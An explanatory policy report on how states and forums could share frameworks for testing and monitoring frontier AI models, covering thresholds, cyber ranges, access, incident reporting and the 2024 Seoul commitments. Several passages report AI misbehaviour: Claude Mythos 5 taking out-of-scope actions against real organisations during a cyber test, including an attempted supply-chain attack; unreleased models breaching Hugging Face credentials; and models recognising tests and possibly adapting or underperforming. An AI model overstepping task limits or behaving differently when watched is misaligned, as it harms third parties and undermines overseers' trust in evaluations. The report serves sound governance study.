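# Shared frameworks for evaluating and monitoring frontier AI models in international dialogues

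## Frontier models, evaluations and the forums where states discuss them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer a medical question and plan a holiday, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Because the frontier moves, a rule that names particular models can go out of date within months. Governments also have no agreed way of deciding which models count as frontier models. In the United States, officials designate "covered frontier models" through a classified process under an executive order of June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an overview for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

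Very few countries produce frontier models, so most governments that take part in talks on testing are discussing models built elsewhere. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A tester might check whether a model can break into a simulated company network, whether it admits its mistakes unprompted, or whether a persistent user can get it to abandon its safeguards. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of how the model will do on the others.

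Monitoring is continued observation of a model and its effects after testing, including repeat tests and incident reports. A single test before release isn't enough, because models change after testing. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that a model's abilities can grow after release, when outsiders train it further on their own data. They add that how well large language models write code surprised even the developers. Incidents can also happen before release. At an expert meeting in July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant pointed to a recent case in which OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models breached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

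A standard is a published, agreed way of doing or measuring something. Anyone may use it, but it is compulsory only where a law or contract refers to it. A shared framework is a broader set of agreed rules on which models to test, for what, how, by whom and when, and how to report the results. For example, a standard might define what counts as a solved task, but it would take a framework to require that a particular institute count the solved tasks before a model's release and that someone read the results.

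### Why states want common tests

A company can train a model in one country, run it from data centres in a second and sell it in a hundred more. The nine governments and nine companies behind the Paris Call of November 2026 started from the premise that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", and wrote that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. The official text is the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). For a country that imports its AI, the practical worry is that models have been tested only abroad, under rules it had no part in writing.

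Evaluation results can also be hard to compare. Suppose two laboratories test the same model on the same hundred software faults. The first allows one attempt at each fault, and the model repairs 40. The second allows five attempts and counts a fault as repaired if any of them works. If attempts are independent and each has a 40% chance of success on every fault, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and the second laboratory reports a score of 92. But suppose the model has an 80% chance of repairing half the faults at each attempt and can never repair the other half. The first laboratory would still report 40, but the second would report only about 50.

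Neither laboratory has made a mistake, but if a government has set a threshold of 60, the score at which a stated action must follow, the first laboratory would let the model through and the second might not. A reader cannot convert one score into the other without knowing how difficulty is distributed across the faults, which the overall score does not show. Besides the number of attempts, laboratories also choose the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use and how long it may work.

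Developers have their own reason to want common tests, because each country otherwise asks them for something different. Under the American executive order, developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives the access period no evaluative purpose beyond identifying which models it covers. The European Union has binding legislation on general-purpose models, and California has its own law, SB 53, with public incident reporting in four risk categories. Kerry and colleagues expect that common approaches to risk will both help companies build for a global market and strengthen national efforts.

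That last expectation is open to doubt. A company saves money whenever two countries accept the same test, whether the test is demanding or weak, and a government with strict rules may be worse off. At the UN's talks in July 2026, the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Countries can also agree on tests without creating a single world authority to run them. Kerry and colleagues think it premature to consolidate AI governance in one body. They prefer many overlapping forums, partly because duplication works as a natural experiment in which some efforts fail and others do better than expected. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, went further and rejected centralised oversight outright at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

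### The forums and what each can decide

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) concludes that no single institution can meet all the demands placed on scientific reports about AI. The same reasoning applies to tests and helps explain why there are so many forums. Governments accept findings more readily when they have helped to draft them, but drafting with governments is slow. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, representatives of 195 states approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and the full cycle typically takes five to seven years. Independent scientists can move faster but carry less political weight. Peer-reviewed research is more rigorous, but companies have not published the newest facts about AI.

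The AI summits are the best known of the forums. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Geneva will host the next on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Heads of government, ministers and company executives attend. The host sets the agenda, which is partly why it changes so much between summits. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU backed a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nolan found that some policymakers thought the New Delhi summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

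Summits produce declarations by states and promises by companies, neither of which has legal force. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) contains the phrase "voluntary and non-binding" three times. The declaration asks for little, which makes wide endorsement easier to get. Both the United States and China endorsed it, and the Indian government's count of endorsers, states and international organisations together, later rose from 88 to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

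The G7 is a much smaller group. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and its leaders' declarations are political commitments. Its main contribution to testing is a voluntary reporting framework for developers, which grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process that Japan launched in 2023. When France hosted the leaders at Évian in June 2026, it also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, who had lunch with the leaders. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. The leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process.

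Actual testing takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are government technical bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its participants are mostly scientists and engineers. They can run tests together and publish methods, but the Network cannot oblige a developer to hand over a model. CAISI, for example, works through agreements with developers, which it made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI's position at home isn't secure either. The June executive order gave its parent agency only a consultative role, and Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new access scheme would connect to CAISI's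 testing.

Scientists also meet without their governments. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since 2023, and the participants sign joint statements. The July 2026 meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe produced only an anonymous summary. It was held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Such meetings are not binding, but participants can raise ideas that no official could yet propose, and sometimes those ideas spread. Participants in the July meeting observed that Chinese AI law now contains the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international safety reports that began at Bletchley. If they are right, reports with no legal force have helped shape the law of a country that builds frontier models.

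The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership, since all 193 member states may take part, alongside companies, academics and civil society. The General Assembly set it up by resolution 79/325, and the first session met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It is a forum for discussion, and its output is a summary by the two co-chairs. A separate panel of 40 scientists supplies the evidence, and the panel's co-chairs deliberately make no policy recommendations. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received before the session, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue may be short-lived, since its present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the scientific panel has three years.

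China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest of the forums and the only one with its own treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. A year later, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards. Most members are from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States or any EU country. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the then 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

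WAICO is based on a treaty rather than a declaration, but testing frontier models is not among its listed priorities. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, lists them as building AI capacity in developing countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. Under the agreement, a Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Speakers at the July meeting dismissed WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. That judgment deserves some caution, because the speakers were anonymous and American and European think tanks convened the meeting only days after the signing. SESEC raises a different possibility, that members with little technical capacity of their own may end up using Chinese-led standards in practice, whatever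 the Council decides.

None of these forums can at present order a developer to run a test. The summits and the G7 produce voluntary promises, and the Network produces methods and test results. The UN Dialogue produces summaries, and the scientists' meetings produce summaries or joint statements. WAICO's agreement legally binds its members, but it governs an organisation, not the testing of models. Binding rules for developers come mainly from national and state legislatures and the EU. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it places duties on states, which must then legislate.

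Membership partly explains this. Kerry and colleagues argue that allies with similar economic and security interests can cooperate most deeply, while a wider group has less common ground to work from. The United States and China have both endorsed texts that required almost nothing, including New Delhi's, and neither signed the Paris Call. However, the camps overlap. Brazil and Kenya belong to WAICO and were also partner countries at the G7's Évian summit.

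### Three degrees of adoption

When a government or company announces that it has adopted a framework, it may mean that it has signed the text (endorsement), done what the text asks (implementation), or had someone else check that it did (verified compliance). For example, a developer might promise to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks and to publish the results. It endorses the framework when it signs, and implements it when it runs the tests and publishes the results. Its compliance is verified only when an outsider with enough access confirms that the tests took place as described and that the published figures match the results.

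Endorsement is by far the easiest to count, which is why press releases feature it so often. The New Delhi Declaration, for example, has 91 endorsements. Ratification, as in China's vote on WAICO, is the most formal kind of endorsement because it creates a legal duty, but it does not show that anyone has carried out that duty. Implementation is harder to observe because much of the work happens inside companies, and the public sees only what they choose to release. Implementation also need not follow endorsement. A developer can run every test in a framework it never signed, and an outside evaluator can confirm that it did. A count of signatures would omit that developer but include signatories that have done nothing since signing.

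## What a shared evaluation and monitoring framework would contain

Suppose a developer tells a group of governments that its new model cannot take over a well-defended company network without human help. If the governments want to check this claim rather than take the developer's word for it, they have to agree on which models and risks to cover, what result triggers what action, and which tests to run. They also have to agree on what testers may see and when, what testers publish, what happens after the model is released, when to replace a test, and whether one country accepts another's results.

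### Models, risk domains and thresholds

A framework can select models by the computing power used to train them, by their score on a quick screening test, or by official designation, as the United States does. Regulators can check computing power early and fairly cheaply, but it is only a rough guide to ability. A screening test measures ability more directly, but someone has to run it on many models that turn out to be harmless.

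The framework must also specify which version of a model was tested. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. That version finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could explain the gap. But the newer version also defeated a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had, so a certificate for the first version would have been a poor guide to the second version's capabilities.

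The developer's claim about company networks is similarly ambiguous. It might describe the model that customers use, which refuses many requests for help with hacking, or the same model with those refusals switched off. A government that worries that someone will steal the model, or that users will persuade it not to refuse, needs to know about the version with refusals switched off.

Three risk domains come up repeatedly: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Cyberattacks are the easiest to test because a computer can check whether a simulated break-in succeeded, so a framework limited to easy tests would mostly cover hacking. Testers cannot safely let a model carry out a full biological attack, so they measure parts of the task, such as planning or troubleshooting. Loss of control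 is hard to test because it depends partly on how a model acts when it treats a situation as unmonitored, and testers always monitor it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 systems, in domains that include cyber, chemistry and biology.

A threshold specifies which test results oblige a developer to act. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. When OpenAI assessed its forthcoming Astra model, it wrote that it could not rule this level out. Requiring a developer to rule a level out is stricter than waiting for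 proof that a model is dangerous. The stricter standard suits the claim in the example, because a developer that asserts its model lacks an ability should have to support that assertion.

Governments would separately have to choose what happens when a model crosses the line. Under OpenAI's framework, GPT-6.2 Astra's Critical rating led to stronger safeguards but did not prevent its release. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Governments might accept this result or might want an outsider to attack the safeguards first.

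A shared framework would also have to specify who may change a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be justified, but if each developer makes its own, the threshold is no longer shared. Someone also needs the authority to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

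### Types of test

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer can mark. AISI's consists of 95 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find a hidden piece of data by, for example, breaking a cipher or exploiting a website. On the hardest of these, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Benchmarks are cheap to repeat. GPT-5.5 solved one difficult challenge in under eleven minutes for $1.73. But they measure skills separately, so a model that does well on them may still fail at an attack that requires combining those skills.

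An agent task gives a model a goal, tools and many hours to work. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range so far, is the agent task that comes closest to the developer's claim. A cyber range is a simulated network that testers can attack without hurting anyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, it has no planted weakness for models to find.

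*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research work. Its internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and its machines have automated protection. Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login for it. It had to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research part, without further guidance from AISI. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

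So the developer's claim would be false for the two Astra models, at least with their cyber safeguards off, as they were in this evaluation. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen these behaviors on earlier ranges.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to get past a model's safeguards. A successful attack proves that the safeguards have a hole, but a failed one proves much less, since the next attacker may be cleverer or more patient. Red-teaming would show whether a customer could get the released model to attempt the break-in. Zero Energy could not show this because the safeguards were already off.

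A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers might randomly split 100 novice hackers into two equal groups, give one group the model and the other only a search engine, and count how many in each group get into a test network. If 30 of the 50 succeed with the model and 10 of the 50 succeed without it, the uplift is 40 percentage points. Such studies are slow, and the model may be superseded before the results come in. AISI did not measure uplift with Zero Energy, as Zorz points out. Even if a developer is right that its model cannot break into a network alone, the model could still be very useful to human attackers.

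A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers sometimes learn about propensities by accident while measuring capabilities. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge to measure its hacking skill, and deliberately allowed it internet access, as was AISI's normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the task that affected real people and organisations. In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

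### Access, timing and publication

A tester who can use only the public version of a model can mistake a refusal for an inability, so a serious test of the network claim requires a version with the cyber safeguards removed. Testing a claim about a company's own conduct requires internal records and staff who will answer questions. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks in its offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic also wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and to hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said access is not enough without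 repeatable tests.

Evaluators with deep access to a developer may not be able to publish all the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on such access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered. Anthropic said the redacted material could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. Outsiders still can't check that evidence themselves, but they now have to trust METR rather than Anthropic, which is probably an improvement.

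If AISI published the complete design of a range, developers could train on it, deliberately or not, which would make the test less reliable. Publishing a working attack method could also help criminals. A common report can safely include the model version, which safeguards were on, the number of runs started and finished, the time and money spent, any help from the testers, and known faults in the set-up. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score, for instance, covers only finished runs, so a reader would want to know how many runs ended early and why.

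Testers have little time to evaluate a model before release. According to Constantin, AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days, 10–13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model soon afterwards, and AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, and at that pace four days is enough for only two consecutive runs. Testers therefore have to run many copies at once, which takes a lot of computing power. Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before release than they used to, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) adds that soaring computing costs make the problem worse.

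A test before release also comes too late for some risks, because developers use new models internally first. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and covers a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, that was not tied to any model release. For the network claim, a developer would have to test the model before its staff gave it access to company systems, and again whenever training changed it much.

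### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, part of the work shifts to monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that overseers may need to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions or a strategy that nobody sanctioned. In a common method, one AI model reads another's actions, often along with the reasoning text the other model writes as it works, and blocks anything that looks harmful. In the example, the developer would watch for customers trying to use the model for break-ins, and for the model breaking into something no customer asked it to touch.

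People outside the company learn of incidents through reports, so the framework must specify who has to report, to whom and how soon. The duty should also apply to testers. AISI published an account of the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing about two months later, after restricting internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering their design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic published its own analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October, the same day AISI published an independent one.

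Without a duty to report, a lack of reports is hard to interpret. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in a key field. The absence of reports is decent evidence if people would have noticed and spoken up. It is much weaker evidence that no break-ins have occurred, because attackers never disclose them and victims often don't.

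### When to replace a test

The Zero Energy range took five months to make, and the first strong models to try it beat it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer. The first model to complete The Last Ones, a much easier range, had done so only in April and had failed in most of its attempts.

Once a model solves a range every time, a better model cannot score higher. Zero Energy reached this limit without ever producing an intermediate score. Of the three models AISI tested, Sol scored zero and both Astras received full marks. Cost and speed still separate the two Astras. GPT-6 Astra's median solution cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The range remains useful for testing weaker models, and AISI expects to test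 other companies' models.

A test with many tasks of graded difficulty stays useful for longer. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges against real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 (38%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 (15%). The test can therefore still measure a good deal of improvement. Another remedy is to keep a test's format but update its tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

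A shared framework needs a rule for retiring tests that works faster than a diplomatic conference. States could agree, for example, that a named technical body replaces a test once any model passes 80% of it, and runs the old and new tests side by side for a while so that scores remain comparable. If every signatory had to approve each new version, the framework would often require tests that were already too easy for the models.

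### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one country agrees to accept test results produced in another. This spares developers repeat tests and gives a country with no testing institute more reliable evidence than the developer's own claims.

A government can accept a result without accepting the decision that somebody else drew from it. For example, it could accept that GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's network 12 times out of 12 and still set its own rule about what should happen next. This kind of recognition seems more promising, since governments that disagree about how much risk to tolerate can still agree on a count. But they have to trust the laboratory, and they inherit its mistakes. Zero Energy had a router fault that let models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. AISI disclosed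 the fault, but a government that received only the headline figure would have relied on it without knowing about the error. Recognition therefore depends on access to the full report, including parts that a developer or an intelligence agency may want to keep back.

### What limits trust in a common test

The router fault is an example of a broader concern about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people think it measures. Zero Energy had no human defenders and no human or AI team to respond to an intrusion. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use. It is therefore unclear whether the Astra models could take over a real, guarded company. The test may also have understated the models' abilities. AISI notes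 that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could each have improved the results.

Supporting software can substantially change a model's evaluation results. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models attack a live network and ranked the results. Only Claude Mythos reached the end, but the gap between the models closed once they had an inexpensive "harness", a program that organises a model's work. The original ranking had partly measured how well the testers drew out each model's abilities, a process evaluators call elicitation. A government that relied on that ranking would have worried about only one of the 18 models.

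Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, is a harder problem. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of its test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. This figure alone does not show that the model behaved differently or that it can tell a test from real work. If the model had the same suspicion in 90% of its ordinary jobs, the suspicion would carry almost no information about whether it was being tested.

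Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring an effect. An automated judge using readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 36% for Opus 5.5, an earlier model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way those choices moved, or by how much. This criticism seems fair. A shared framework could require testers to run the same task with and without the clues that reveal it is a test, and to report the difference.

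Test results are less reliable when a model can detect that it is being tested, but some suffer more than others. A model cannot fake recovering a password, so the Astra models' successes are valid whether or not they detected the test. A model could in principle fail on purpose, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than those successes, although there is no sign that it did so. This matters because a developer who claims that a model cannot do something is relying on failures. Good behaviour in a propensity test is weaker evidence still, because a model that detected the test would be expected to behave well.

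When models can recognise tests, evaluators can make the tests more realistic, since inconsistent data or odd responses from a tool can show a model that it is being tested. They can also stop relying on tests alone. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models often recognise tests, and it combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

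AISI's researchers offer a third reply, that bad behaviour in a test should count as evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is not real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. The reply is a good reason not to excuse bad results, but it does not make good results more believable.

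Monitoring models in real use is also getting harder. AISI tracks the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how these doubts accumulate in practice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, before METR's staff had desks at Anthropic. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's checks.

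Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

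The reason for the low estimate matters more than the estimate itself. If a model is safe only because it is not yet capable enough to do serious harm, the finding doesn't carry over to the next model. For example, the success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero to 100 percent between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### The 2023 proposal for a consortium of evaluators

Some of these difficulties were already visible in October 2023, shortly before the first AI summit, when Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues published *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. They argued that there was too little variety among evaluators, that effort was misdirected, and that incentives were perverse. They proposed a single international body of developers and third-party evaluators to coordinate tests and the response to alarming results. They suggested consulting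 interested parties, doing more research, holding workshops, redrafting the plan and raising money before founding the organisation.

Other bodies have since taken up separate parts of the plan. The Network brings together testers from several countries, but developers are not members. METR's exercise with four developers had international implications but was not itself international. Anthropic now works with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which adds some variety, but a company that chooses its evaluators and can redact their findings still faces some of the perverse incentives. Making developers members might not have removed those incentives either, since they would have had a say in the body that tested them.

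The consortium was also meant to help manage "responsible scaling policies", an early name for safety frameworks that tie a developer's safeguards to its test results. Companies at the Seoul summit took up that idea in May 2024, but each promised to write its own framework.

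## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and their Paris deadline

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them. They included the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris just under nine months later, on 10 February 2025. The promise was precise enough for outsiders to count how many companies had kept it.

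### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments' eight numbered paragraphs. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would also set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give specific examples. According to a note at the end, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

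Companies also had to describe their mitigations, including how they would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the most demanding promise in the text, since keeping it could mean giving up an expensive model.

The promises on outside scrutiny are much weaker. Risk assessments should consider results from independent evaluators and home governments, again "as appropriate". Companies would publish how they implement the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They would also explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company that involved no outsiders could meet this commitment by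 saying so.

Each company had to assign roles and resources internally, but the text appointed no outside body to check compliance and set no penalty. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments at the time but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

### Who published

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published detailed policies before Seoul. Magic, an AI coding company that had not yet signed, published one in July 2024, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with such policies that September. MLex (2025) reported that Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. This brought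 the number of signatories to twenty.

By mid-March 2025, about five weeks after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks:

| Status | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
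| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In December 2025 METR still listed the same twelve publishers and the same six companies that had published nothing, so no company that had missed the deadline had caught up since mid-March.

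The timing suggests that the deadline had some effect. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the scientific report that Bengio leads, also counts at least twelve companies with frameworks and says that over half of them announced theirs in 2025. If these are METR's twelve, at least seven companies published between New Year and mid-March. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models could also explain the timing, because it was being drafted that winter and companies that expected to need a framework anyway had a reason to write one. The deadline did not prompt every signatory to publish, since MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before it and then published nothing.

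xAI is the clearest case of late publication. It released a draft in February 2025, then missed its own date for the final version, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported that May. The final version came out in August, six months after the Paris summit.

METR's list records only that a document exists, and METR says that listing one does not endorse its substance. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test. It judged whether each of the original sixteen companies had done everything it promised, and found that most had not, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

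The counts differ because the twelve documents do not all contain the same elements. In the December update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six contain all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's contains none. The Seoul text also allows thresholds based on something other than capability, so a gap in METR's table does not prove a breach. But it is hard to see how a framework with no halting conditions could fulfil the promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous.

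### One threshold in three frameworks

Biological weapons are a good subject for comparison because most of the frameworks cover them. METR quotes the following thresholds in its December 2025 analysis.

OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon's threshold applies when a model gives non-experts "material uplift" over other publicly available research and tools that would let them reliably produce and deploy a weapon. xAI requires that a system answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions before it is released.

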